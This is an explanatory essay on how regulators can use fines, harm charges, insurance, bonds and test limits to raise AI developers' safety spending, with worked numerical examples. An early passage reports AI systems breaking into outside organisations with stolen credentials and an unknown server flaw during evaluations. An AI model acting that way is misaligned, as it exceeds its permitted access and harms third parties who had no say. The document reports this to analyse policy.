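# How regulators can set penalties and subsidies for AI developers' safety spending when firms respond

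## What would a fine or subsidy for AI safety correct?

A regulator might use fines, taxes or subsidies to raise safety investment, which is the money, computing power and staff time that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer spends to make harm from its systems less likely or less severe. It funds work such as testing a model before release, securing it against theft and watching for misuse afterwards. A profit-seeking developer will do some of this work without any intervention. The economic case for intervening is that the developer will probably do too little, because it pays the whole cost of the work but would bear only part of the harm that the work prevents.

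### Who pays for safety and who bears the harm

The cost of safety research to a developer is clearest in computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. These uses compete for the same chips, so when a developer spends an hour of chip time on safety research, it alone bears the loss of the revenue or model progress that hour could have produced.

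External harm is the part of the damage from an AI system that falls on people other than its developer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026, including an intrusion that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in July. Its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the start-up's servers. Nine days later Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google and Meta disclosed similar episodes. The affected organisations had no say in how carefully the developers ran their tests.

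The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, classes this as a market failure because companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The evidence that developers actually spend too little is weaker than the theoretical argument. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic theory and research in other fields.

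Cybersecurity is a close parallel. The US Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that firms may rationally under-invest in security when part of the damage from an attack falls on others. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues, 2015) suggests a further reason within the firm. Managers may find it harder to get funding for security than for a product whose sales they can count, because nobody can observe a breach that did not happen.

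The share of resources that AI developers devote to safety doesn't show whether they devote too little, because that depends on how much harm another percentage point would prevent. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6% of the company's research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. A group of researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

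Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. A company can lose its users' trust through a risky release, according to the 2025 edition of the safety report. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors were rewarding caution, some of the benefit of safety work comes back to the developer, though we can't tell how much from one day's trading. Voluntary spending is consistent with the theory, which predicts that a developer will spend something on safety but stop too early.

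### Pigou's remedy and four instruments

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Pigou compared what an extra unit of investment returns to the investor with what it returns to society. A factory owner who pays to prevent smoke, for example, spares the neighbours damage to their buildings and extra spending on laundry and lighting. The neighbours pay the owner nothing for this, so owners buy too little smoke prevention. Changing the terms of a contract would not help, because the neighbours have no contract with the owner. Pigou proposed "bounties and taxes", with the state subsidising investments that benefit outsiders and taxing those that harm them. In the modern version, a corrective (or Pigouvian) charge equals the external harm an action causes, so that the firm takes that harm into account.

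Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) discusses the same smoking factory and disputes the usual conclusion that its owner should be liable for the damage. Coase argued that when bargaining is easy, the people involved can reach an efficient agreement without the state. Neighbours who lose more from the smoke than prevention would cost can pay the factory to prevent it. That solution suits AI accidents poorly. Hugging Face could hardly have bargained with OpenAI over an intrusion it had no reason to expect, and the possible victims of the next accident are too numerous to negotiate together.

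A regulator can use four instruments to apply Pigou's idea, and they differ in what triggers the payment. A developer pays a fine for breaking a rule when it misses a required standard, for instance by skipping a mandatory test, whether or not anyone is harmed. It pays a charge for harm caused only after an accident, and the charge grows with the damage. Pigou found something similar in Britain's National Insurance Act, which could make an employer or a water company pay the extra expense when its neglect had produced an exceptionally high sickness rate.

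A tax on a risky activity applies to every unit of the activity, however carefully it is done. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data centres' electricity, carbon emissions and the number of computing operations as possible things to tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Electricity is easy to meter, but a developer can lower the tax only by using less of it, not by making its model safer. The tax may therefore shrink the activity without making what remains any more careful. It can still raise money for safety. Faivre and Cen count funding for regulators among the main reasons to tax AI, and Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

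A subsidy reduces what a developer pays for safety work, for example through a grant or a tax credit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares minimum standards, fines for accidents and subsidies in a mathematical model of the AI industry, and finds that each can raise safety investment. Standards and fines reduce firms' profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies require public money. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

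### The regulator moves first

The effect of all these instruments depends on how the developer responds. The regulator announces its rates, and the developer then decides how much to spend on safety. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and *Mechanism Design for Investment Regulation under Herding* (2026) describes the regulation of investors the same way. The developer's best response is the choice that best serves its interests, given the regulator's rules and what its rivals do.

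A regulator that wants a particular result therefore has to reason backwards. It works out how developers would best respond to each rate it might set, then picks the rate whose response it prefers. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) does this for two players. It first finds the choice that maximizes the payoff of the player who moves last, then puts that response into the earlier player's problem and solves it. When several developers respond at the same time, the regulator has to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each firm is already making its best response to the others.

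Assuming that a developer makes its best response to a fine or subsidy is demanding. The developer must know how much each extra million dollars of safety spending reduces the risk, and must adjust as soon as the rate changes. It might instead learn slowly, by imitation or trial and error. A slow learner may end up spending as much as a developer that calculates, but it runs a higher risk in the meantime. A regulator that mistook the first year's reaction for the final one would also wrongly conclude that its rate was too low.

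### A worked example

Suppose that a single developer is about to release a model and spends x million dollars on safety. The chance of a serious accident is

p(x) = 0.10 × e^(−x/50)

where e is the constant 2.718. With no safety spending the chance is 10%, and every further 34.7 million dollars cuts it in half, so the early millions achieve more than the later ones. An accident would cost the developer itself 1,000 million dollars and would cause external harm of 5,000 million dollars. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real company.

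The developer wants to minimise its safety spending plus its own expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by the chance of an accident:

x + 1,000 × 0.10 × e^(−x/50) = x + 100 × e^(−x/50)

Another million dollars is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a million. The derivative of the second term gives this reduction as 2 × e^(−x/50) million. The developer stops spending when the reduction falls to 1 million, where e^(−x/50) is one half. That gives x = 50 × ln 2, or 34.7 million dollars, and an accident chance of 5%.

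An accident costs society 6,000 million dollars, so the sum to minimise is x + 600 × e^(−x/50). The same step now gives 12 × e^(−x/50) = 1, and x = 50 × ln 12, or 124.2 million dollars. This is 89.6 million dollars more than the developer chooses to spend. The extra spending would lower the accident chance to 0.83%, about 1 in 120, and cut total expected harm from 300 million dollars to 50 million. The developer stops earlier because the next million would save it only about one million, though it would save everyone else about five. Some risk remains at the social optimum because each further million beyond 124.2 million dollars would prevent less than a million dollars of expected harm.

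The extra spending is large but modest compared with the harm at stake. Using a cybersecurity model that also has a private and an external loss, Gordon and colleagues showed that counting the external loss raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. In the example, the expected external loss before any safety spending is 500 million dollars, and the increase of 89.6 million is 18% of that.

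Now let the regulator charge the developer 5,000 million dollars for each accident. An accident then costs the developer 6,000 million dollars, exactly what it costs society. The developer faces the same sum as society and chooses the same 124.2 million. For any charge of t million dollars, its best response is x = 50 × ln((1,000 + t)/500), which gives these results:

| Charge per accident ($ million) | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Spending plus expected harm ($ million) |
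|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | 5.0% | 334.7 |
| 1,000 | 69.3 | 2.5% | 219.3 |
| 2,500 | 97.3 | 1.4% | 183.0 |
| 5,000 | 124.2 | 0.83% | 174.2 |
| 10,000 | 154.6 | 0.45% | 181.8 |

The last column excludes the charge itself, which only transfers money from the developer to the state. A charge of 10,000 million dollars reduces risk more than the corrective charge does but leaves society worse off, because the developer spends more on the last reductions in risk than they are worth. Setting the charge at half or double the right level costs society less than 10 million dollars, compared with 160 million for no charge. A flat tax on the computing power behind the model would leave the developer's safety spending at 34.7 million dollars, because the developer would owe the same tax however much it spent on safety.

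A corrective charge is appealing in large part because the regulator needs to know the size of the external harm but not the curve that links spending to risk. Tsoy, for instance, uses a curve on which accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety training. The best level of spending would be different on that curve, but the right charge would still equal the external harm. A regulator that wanted to order the right level of spending directly would have to calculate the 124.2 million itself.

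If courts already made the developer pay victims 2,000 million dollars after an accident, the corrective charge would fall to 3,000 million, because the developer would otherwise pay twice for the same harm. How much courts would award is unclear. The 2026 safety report says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI harms, which are hard to trace to particular design choices and involve several companies.

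The example leaves out several difficulties that a real regulator faces. Its developer has no rivals, whereas *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition and the struggle to survive push AI firms' care over extreme risks below the efficient level. In the example, the regulator knows the external harm, nobody hides information, every accident is discovered, and the developer can pay 5,000 million dollars in full. Nobody has to measure safety work either. A subsidy would require that measurement, which Gan considers hard because the same research can make a model both safer and more capable. Finally, the developer adjusts immediately and any accident follows immediately, while a real company may decide its spending years before the harm appears.

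## How large must a fine be to change what a developer spends?

The developer in the worked example paid 5,000 million dollars after every accident. A real developer may not pay every time, because an accident may go undiscovered, investigators may fail to trace it to the developer, or the developer may lose in court but not have the money. A regulator can raise the charge to make up for accidents that go unpunished, but raising it has no effect on a developer that already could not pay.

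### The expected fine

The economic theory of deterrence starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People offend when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. A firm that cares only about its average profit complies when the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what it saves by not complying.

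Suppose the law requires the developer in the example to spend 124.2 million dollars on safety. If it spends only the 34.7 million it would choose anyway, it saves 89.6 million, but its own expected loss from accidents rises by 41.7 million, so it gains 47.9 million from the breach. If the regulator discovers one breach in four, the fine must exceed four times that gain, or about 192 million dollars. A fine of 150 million would not deter the breach, even though it is more than three times the gain, because the developer would expect to pay only 37.5 million.

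A charge for harm has to reflect the damage rather than the developer's saving. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the rule, which goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham:

charge = harm ÷ chance of being held to account

If investigators trace half of all serious accidents to the developer and can prove their case in half of those, the developer pays for one accident in four. The regulator must then raise the charge from 5,000 million dollars to 20,000 million to keep the average payment at 5,000 million per accident and safety spending at 124.2 million. If the regulator left the charge at 5,000 million, the average payment would fall to 1,250 million per accident. The developer would then spend 75.2 million on safety, and the chance of an accident would be 2.2% instead of 0.83%.

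The regulator could also try to catch more offenders, but that requires inspectors and courts, whereas a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines an enormous fine with a tiny chance of conviction. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the fine takes the offender's entire wealth, and the expected fine should fall slightly short of the harm because closing that gap through better detection would cost more than it is worth. A smaller fine is enough to deter offenders who dislike risk.

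But very large penalties can reduce the chance of conviction. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, and Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that offenders work harder to avoid detection. A developer facing a $20 billion penalty has a strong reason to keep few records of its safety tests. If that cut the chance of being held to account from one in four to one in eight, the right penalty would double to $40 billion, giving the developer even more reason to hide evidence.

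### Flat and graded fines

A fine for missing a required standard can be flat, or it can grow with the shortfall. A flat fine is the same whether the developer misses the standard by $1 million or $80 million, so a developer that has decided to break the rule has no reason to spend more than the $34.7 million it would have spent without the rule.

A graded fine charges the developer r million dollars for each million it spends below the standard. If the regulator discovers one breach in four, each further million of safety spending saves the developer r/4 million in expected fines and also reduces its own expected loss from accidents. Its best response is to spend x = 50 × ln(2/(1 − r/4)) million, up to the required 124.2 million. The table compares this with a flat fine equal to the graded fine for a developer spending 34.7 million.

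| Graded fine per missing million ($ million) | Spending under the graded fine ($ million) | Flat fine of the same size ($ million) | Spending under the flat fine ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | 0 | 34.7 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 89.6 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 179.2 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 104.0 | 268.8 | 124.2 |
| 3.33 | 124.2 | 298.6 | 124.2 |
| 5 | 124.2 | 447.9 | 124.2 |

The flat fine has no effect until it exceeds 192 million dollars, and then it produces full compliance at once. That makes it the more economical choice for a regulator that knows what compliance costs. A regulator that underestimates this cost and sets the fine too low gets no extra safety spending from a flat fine, but still gets some from a graded one. If developers' costs differ, some comply fully under a flat fine and the others ignore the rule. The graded fine requires better measurement, because the regulator has to establish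 how much safety work is missing, not just that some is.

Neither fine gives a developer a reason to spend more than the standard requires. A developer that meets the standard owes nothing, so spending another million dollars on safety cannot reduce its fine. Polinsky and Shavell prove the same for a rule based on fault. If a party pays for an accident only when it took less than the required care, it takes exactly the required care.

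They also show that such a party does too much of the risky activity. At 124.2 million dollars of safety spending, each release in the example still imposes 41.7 million dollars of expected harm on outsiders. A developer takes this harm into account when deciding whether to release another model if it must pay for accidents regardless of fault, but not if it pays only for breaking the rule.

### When the developer cannot pay

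Someone who causes harm may escape the full penalty because nobody takes them to court or because they can't afford to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call these the disappearing defendant problem and the judgment-proof problem. Setting the fine at the harm divided by the chance of being held to account solves the disappearing defendant problem, but more developers will be unable to pay the larger fine.

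In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed how people and firms behave when they could be liable for more than they own. Someone with assets of 30,000 dollars who may have to pay 100,000 will behave as if the liability were 30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. Shavell's business example is an electric utility with 100 million dollars in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not and then operate it with too little care.

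Suppose the developer can pay at most 2,000 million dollars after covering its own losses from an accident. A charge of 5,000 million then has the same effect as one of 2,000 million. If the developer is certain to pay, it spends 50 × ln(3,000/500), or 89.6 million dollars, and the chance of an accident is 1.7%. If it pays for only one accident in four, it expects to pay 500 million per accident and spends 54.9 million, and the chance of an accident is 3.3%. Raising the charge to 20,000 million, as the formula recommends, would not change either figure.

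The shortfall in spending grows with the size of the disaster. If the external harm were $50 billion instead of $5 billion, the best level of safety spending would rise to $231 million, but the developer would still spend at most $89.6 million because it would still have only $2 billion to lose. The developer also has a reason to favor preventing small accidents over preventing disasters. A measure that prevents $1 million of expected harm saves the developer up to $1 million in expected charges if the harm comes from small accidents, but only $40,000 if it comes from $50 billion disasters.

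An extreme catastrophe might leave no developer to pay a penalty, no working court to order payment and no victims to receive it. A penalty due after such an event adds nothing to the developer's expected costs, however large it is. The developer would still have a reason to be careful, because it would fear for its own survival.

How well this describes real AI companies depends on their size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would be unable to pay about 20 billion dollars in damages. It treats competition and overconfidence as bigger problems for them. Smaller developers are more likely to be unable to pay. The largest catastrophes would cause more than 20 billion dollars in damages, and even a rich company could be unable to cover them.

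The law can sometimes reach more assets by making a parent company or a lender liable. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if the additional party has money at stake and can control what the injurer does. A manager can also go to prison even when the company has no money, though prison is costly for society.

A rule based on fault also leads a developer with limited assets to spend more on safety. In the example, if the developer owes damages only when it has spent less than 124.2 million dollars, meeting that standard removes its whole liability. Under a charge for every accident, the same spending only makes payment less likely. If the developer always has to pay when at fault, it complies once it has about 1,600 million dollars to lose, so the 2,000 million that previously led to 89.6 million of safety spending now leads to the full 124.2 million. If it expects to pay only one time in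 four, its spending falls back to 54.9 million.

### Charging for risk before harm occurs

The most direct remedy is to penalise a developer for the risk it takes, while it can still pay. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing 10 million dollars of harm. The state can charge the firm 10 million dollars after a spill or 1 million dollars for using the tank. Both charges give the firm the same incentive if it can pay them in full, but a firm with 2 million dollars in assets can pay only the smaller one.

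The AI developer's expected external harm is 500 million dollars if it spends nothing on safety, 250 million if it spends 34.7 million and 41.7 million if it spends 124.2 million. If the regulator charges the developer this expected harm at release, the developer's best choice is to spend 124.2 million. If the regulator discovers only one risky release in four, it can get the same result by multiplying the charge by four. The charge for spending nothing on safety is then 2,000 million, which the developer can just afford.

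The drawback of charging for risk in advance is that the regulator has to estimate how likely damage is, whereas after an accident it has to value damage that has already happened. Polinsky and Shavell count avoiding that estimate as an advantage of waiting until harm occurs. With AI, developers and regulators may also disagree widely about the size of the risk.

A regulator that enforces a minimum standard doesn't have to set a charge for every level of risk, and it can use much smaller penalties. The breach in the earlier example gained the developer 47.9 million dollars. A fine of 2,000 million dollars would deter it even if the regulator discovered only 2.4% of breaches. The regulator must still know what standard to set. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving this task to private bodies that the government authorises.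 Developers certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they injure) when customers misuse their models. Liability law would then give certified developers no financial reason to go beyond the standard to prevent that kind of harm.

### When liability insurance reduces risk

Insurance can replace a rare payment that a developer could not afford with a regular premium that it can. But a developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear. Proposals therefore usually make insurance compulsory.

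How requiring insurance affects safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's safety work. Suppose the developer in the example buys full cover for the 5,000 million dollars of external harm. If the insurer can observe the work and sets the premium equal to the expected damage, the premium works like the charge for risk at release, and the developer again spends 124.2 million. If the insurer cannot observe the work, it must charge the same premium however careful the developer is. The developer then considers only its own uninsured loss and spends 34.7 million. Without insurance it would have spent 89.6 million to protect its assets, so in this case the requirement reduces safety.

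Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. The best insurance requirement does better than the best minimum asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but may do worse when they cannot. Paying the premium can itself weaken the incentive to be careful, because someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose.

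A 2001 Texas law required oil drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its history of safe operation. Using state records, Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so part of the improvement came from a change in who drilled rather than from each driller taking more care.

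*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects cases from other industries. Car insurers jointly funded a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. In other cases, insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Cristian Trout, the article's author, expects insurance to help most with large, rare accidents that injure outsiders, because customers do little to discipline firms over these. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund the research.

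Frontier AI only partly meets the Texas conditions. Insurers could judge a driller by its record, but they have no comparable history of AI catastrophes from which to set premiums. Inspection is also difficult. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier developers' safety practices and testing as highly opaque. The Texas law also mainly affected small firms with few assets, whereas a handful of large companies train the most capable AI models.

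The insurance industry's capacity is a further limit. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about 20 billion dollars for one company. Existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but they almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. American nuclear power faced a similar limit, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap does not limit the harm itself. An operator therefore gains nothing under that law from preventing damage above the cap.

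Trout proposes requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that its members own. The insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and it could fund safety research that benefits all its members. The requirement would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the loss would stay within the company. This arrangement could make inspection worthwhile, but the insurer would still have to estimate the chance of events that have never occurred. Compulsory insurance is therefore most promising for smaller developers and for accidents that insurers can afford to cover. For the largest catastrophes, the case for it depends more on the insurer's inspections than on its ability to pay.

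### Bonds posted in advance

A developer could instead deposit a bond before releasing a model and lose it after a serious accident. Bankruptcy often leaves little to collect. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, said when discussing oilfield pollution in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), "If the money is gone, the money is gone." A bond prevents the company from paying the money to shareholders or hiding it before victims can claim it.

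But a bond can secure only money that the developer has or can raise. In the example, a bond of 2,000 million dollars guarantees the payment that already led the developer to spend 89.6 million on safety, so it raises spending further only if the developer would otherwise have avoided paying. A bond of 5,000 million would raise safety spending to the full 124.2 million if investors supplied the missing 3,000 million. If they refused, the developer would have to leave the market, even if its model was worth far more than the 41.7 million dollars of external harm expected from a careful release. Shavell raises this objection to minimum asset rules and finds that the best requirement is generally smaller than the possible harm. A bond also doesn't help investigators trace an accident to its source.

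Texas's oil regulator also collects bonds before companies start operating, and bases the amount on how many wells a company has. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth a combined total of more than 50 billion dollars filed for bankruptcy in the state in a single year, leaving many abandoned wells. The head of Commission Shift, a group that follows the regulator, expected taxpayers to pay for plugging them. An oil regulator can at least estimate the cost of plugging a well, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI accident. Harm from AI might also appear years after release, so the state would have to decide how long to hold a developer's bond.

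### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could also punish a developer for risking a disaster by awarding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm a victim suffered, after smaller incidents. Suppose that near misses are five times as likely as serious accidents at every level of safety spending, and that at most one near miss happens per release. Replacing the charge for accidents with a payment of 1,000 million dollars for each near miss would cost the developer as much on average as a charge of 5,000 million per accident. The developer could afford the payment and would spend 124.2 million on safety.

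Penalizing near misses works only if the precautions that prevent them also prevent catastrophes. A developer might eliminate embarrassing minor incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. The penalty must also be larger when some near misses go undiscovered. If courts learn of one in four, it has to rise to 4,000 million dollars, which is again more than the developer has. A penalty capped at 2,000 million dollars leads to 97.3 million dollars of safety spending.

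Developers often discover these incidents themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude's intrusions, and a penalty of 1,000 million dollars per discovery would give them a reason not to look. The court could set a lower penalty for developers that come forward. In the example, a developer that stays silent expects to lose a quarter of 2,000 million dollars, so it will report a near miss if reporting costs less than 500 million. A penalty just below 500 million would again lead to about 97.3 million dollars of safety spending, and the regulator would learn of every near miss the developer found.

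## What if developers and the regulator disagree about the risk?

A charge for accidents changes a developer's behaviour only to the extent that the developer expects to pay it, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the threat, while LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, dismissed such concerns as overblown.

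Suppose the developer in the worked example thinks accidents are half as likely as the regulator does, and the regulator is right. An accident would cost the developer $1,000 million in its own losses plus a $5,000 million charge, but the developer's estimate of its expected loss is half what it should be. It therefore spends $89.6 million on safety instead of $124.2 million, which raises the chance of an accident from 0.83% to 1.7%.

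If the regulator instead charges for expected external harm at release, using its own estimate, the developer's optimism doesn't reduce the charge. The developer still underestimates its own loss, so it spends $119.9 million on safety. To close the remaining gap, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is.

### A model of testing and release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem in the decision to release a system whose dangers nobody yet knows. In their model, a single developer has already built the system and sells licences to households over two periods. Each licence sold can harm every household, including those that don't use the system.

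In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test, selling to a limited group to learn about the harm. A larger test is more likely to produce information. Everyone sees the results, and the developer then decides whether to sell to all households in the second period or withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example.

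Without regulation, the developer compares the price of a licence with the harm it suffers itself, which is at most the harm to one household. It therefore releases too widely and withdraws too rarely. The developer is also at least as optimistic about the risk as the regulator, and the model treats their initial difference of opinion as fixed.

An example with invented numbers shows what the regulator wants. There are 100 million households, and a licence is worth $50 to each of them. Each licence causes either no harm or $2,000 of harm in total across all households. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 40%, so it expects harm of $800 per licence. A test on 4 million households is certain to reveal whether licences cause harm, and a test on 1 million has a 50% chance of doing so. The two periods count equally, and the developer suffers none of the harm.

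Each household in the test costs society $750 on average, the expected harm of $800 less the $50 benefit. In return, the test may show that the system is harmless, and all 100 million households can then use it in the second period. If the test reveals nothing, the regulator wants the developer to withdraw the system. For a test on n million households, where n is at most 4, the expected net benefit in millions of dollars is

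1,500 × √n − 750 × n

This is largest at n = 1. The best test therefore covers 1 million households and has an expected net benefit of $750 million.

### Charging after harm and before it

The charge after harm in the model equals the number of households multiplied by the harm each actually suffers. It works when the developer and the regulator share the same beliefs. The developer has no rivals, so it sets the price at the full $50 that a licence is worth to the buyer, and its revenue equals the benefit to users. Revenue minus the charge therefore equals the net benefit to society, so the developer makes the most profit by choosing the test and release that are best for society.

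An optimistic developer expects to pay less. If it puts the chance of harm at 20%, it expects a charge of $400 per licence and tests the system on 4 million households. If it puts the chance at 2%, it expects to pay $40, which is less than the price, so it releases the system to everyone immediately. In general, the developer overestimates the net benefit of each licence by the difference between the harm the regulator expects and the harm the developer expects.

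The charge before harm equals the number of households multiplied by the harm the regulator expects each to suffer. In the example, it is $800 per licence in the first period. In the second period, it is zero if the test shows that the system is harmless, $2,000 if it shows that the system is harmful, and $800 if it is inconclusive. The developer has to pay these amounts whatever it believes about the risk.

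Guerreiro and colleagues show that this charge still needs two corrections when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. One covers harm to the developer itself, which the developer underestimates. This correction is tiny in a population of millions, because the developer suffers no more than one household does.

The correction for the value of testing matters more. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 20% thinks a conclusive test has an 80% chance of clearing the system, while the regulator puts that chance at 60%. The developer therefore overvalues the test and runs a larger one than it should, even though it pays the regulator's full estimate of the harm. The table shows the size of the test under each charge and the first-period rate that would bring the test back to 1 million households.

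| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | Test size, charge after harm | Test size, charge before harm | First-period charge per licence that gives the right test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 million | 1 million | $800 |
| 20% | 4 million | 1.8 million | $1,050 |
| 2% | 100 million (full release) | 2.7 million | $1,275 |

A developer's optimism does much more damage under the charge after harm than under the charge before harm. If the regulator's estimate is correct, the 2% developer's test under the charge before harm still has a net benefit of about $450 million, while the developer's full release under the charge after harm has an expected net cost of $72 billion.

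The regulator could correct the charge before harm if it knew what the developer believed. It can't observe this, and asking wouldn't help, because the developer that puts the chance of harm at 2% could claim to believe 40% and pay $800 per licence instead of $1,275. Executives' past interviews wouldn't help for long either, because executives would choose their words differently once an optimistic remark raised their company's bill.

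Raising the charge that developers pay after harm has the same problem. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) note in an earlier version of their paper that an optimistic developer would have to pay more than the actual damage. Developers would again have a reason to feign pessimism.

### Why testing and approval can do better

Suppose that, instead of asking developers, the regulator charges them all the same rate per licence. At $1,050, the 20% developer tests on the right number of households, but the 40% developer tests on only about 560,000 and the 2% developer on 1.5 million. The best single rate balances these errors on average. Guerreiro and colleagues call this kind of charge a linear tax because the total is proportional to the number of licences.

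A linear tax fails only in the first period. By the second, the regulator has seen the test results and knows whether it wants the system on the market. It can then set the tax to zero if it wants the system released, or to the full price if it doesn't, and every developer will respond in the same way.

The regulator can avoid the error in the first period by limiting the test to 1 million households. Every developer in the example would sell to more people if it could, so each sells exactly 1 million licences, whatever it believes about the risk. After the test, the regulator uses only its own estimate and the public test results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or order its withdrawal. The regulator would skip the test for a system with expected harm below $50 per licence. The limit also works on a developer that could not pay a large charge.

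Financial regulators use a similar arrangement. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of users. More than 50 regulators have since adopted them, according to Guerreiro and colleagues.

They also acknowledge that a nonlinear tax could achieve the same result as testing and approval. Their appendix describes a discontinuous tax that is zero if the developer sells exactly the right number of licences. At any other number, it takes all of the developer's revenue and, in the first period, the expected value of what the developer would learn. Their argument is therefore against a uniform rate per licence, not against taxes in general.

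Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, describe a legal limit as a tax that is zero up to the permitted amount and prohibitively high above it.

### When the regulator doesn't know what safety costs

Developers may know the cost of safety work much better than the regulator does. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a planner that is unsure of costs should set a price and let firms choose the amount, or order an amount directly. If the planner knew the costs and benefits exactly, either method would give the same result. When it is mistaken about costs, a price can produce the wrong amount, while a fixed amount cannot adjust to what the work really costs. Weitzman's approximation is

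advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), c is how quickly marginal cost rises as the firm does more, and b is how quickly the benefit of another unit falls. A price does better when c is larger than b.

Suppose the regulator thinks the right amount of safety work is 10 units, where the last unit costs $10 million and is worth $10 million. Each unit costs $0.5 million more than the one before, but the cost of every unit turns out to be $2 million higher or lower than the regulator expected. If the regulator pays $10 million per unit, the developer does 6 units when costs are high and 14 when they are low.

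Whether that response is good depends on how quickly the benefit of extra units falls. If each unit is worth $2 million less than the one before, the right amounts are 9.2 and 10.8 units. Ordering 10 units comes much closer to these than paying per unit does, and is worth $12 million more on average. If each unit is worth only $0.1 million less, the right amounts are 6.7 and 13.3, and paying per unit is better by $3.2 million.

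The benefit of adding more protection falls steeply once it reaches a threshold. One of Weitzman's examples is a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's offence. Security just strong enough to stop thieves from copying an AI model is similar, because slightly weaker security may be nearly useless and much stronger security may add little.

Weitzman also points out that fixed requirements can be easier to check. Nobody can easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed a particular technology. An AI regulator may likewise find it easier to check that a developer has passed a security test than to measure its safety work on a continuous scale.

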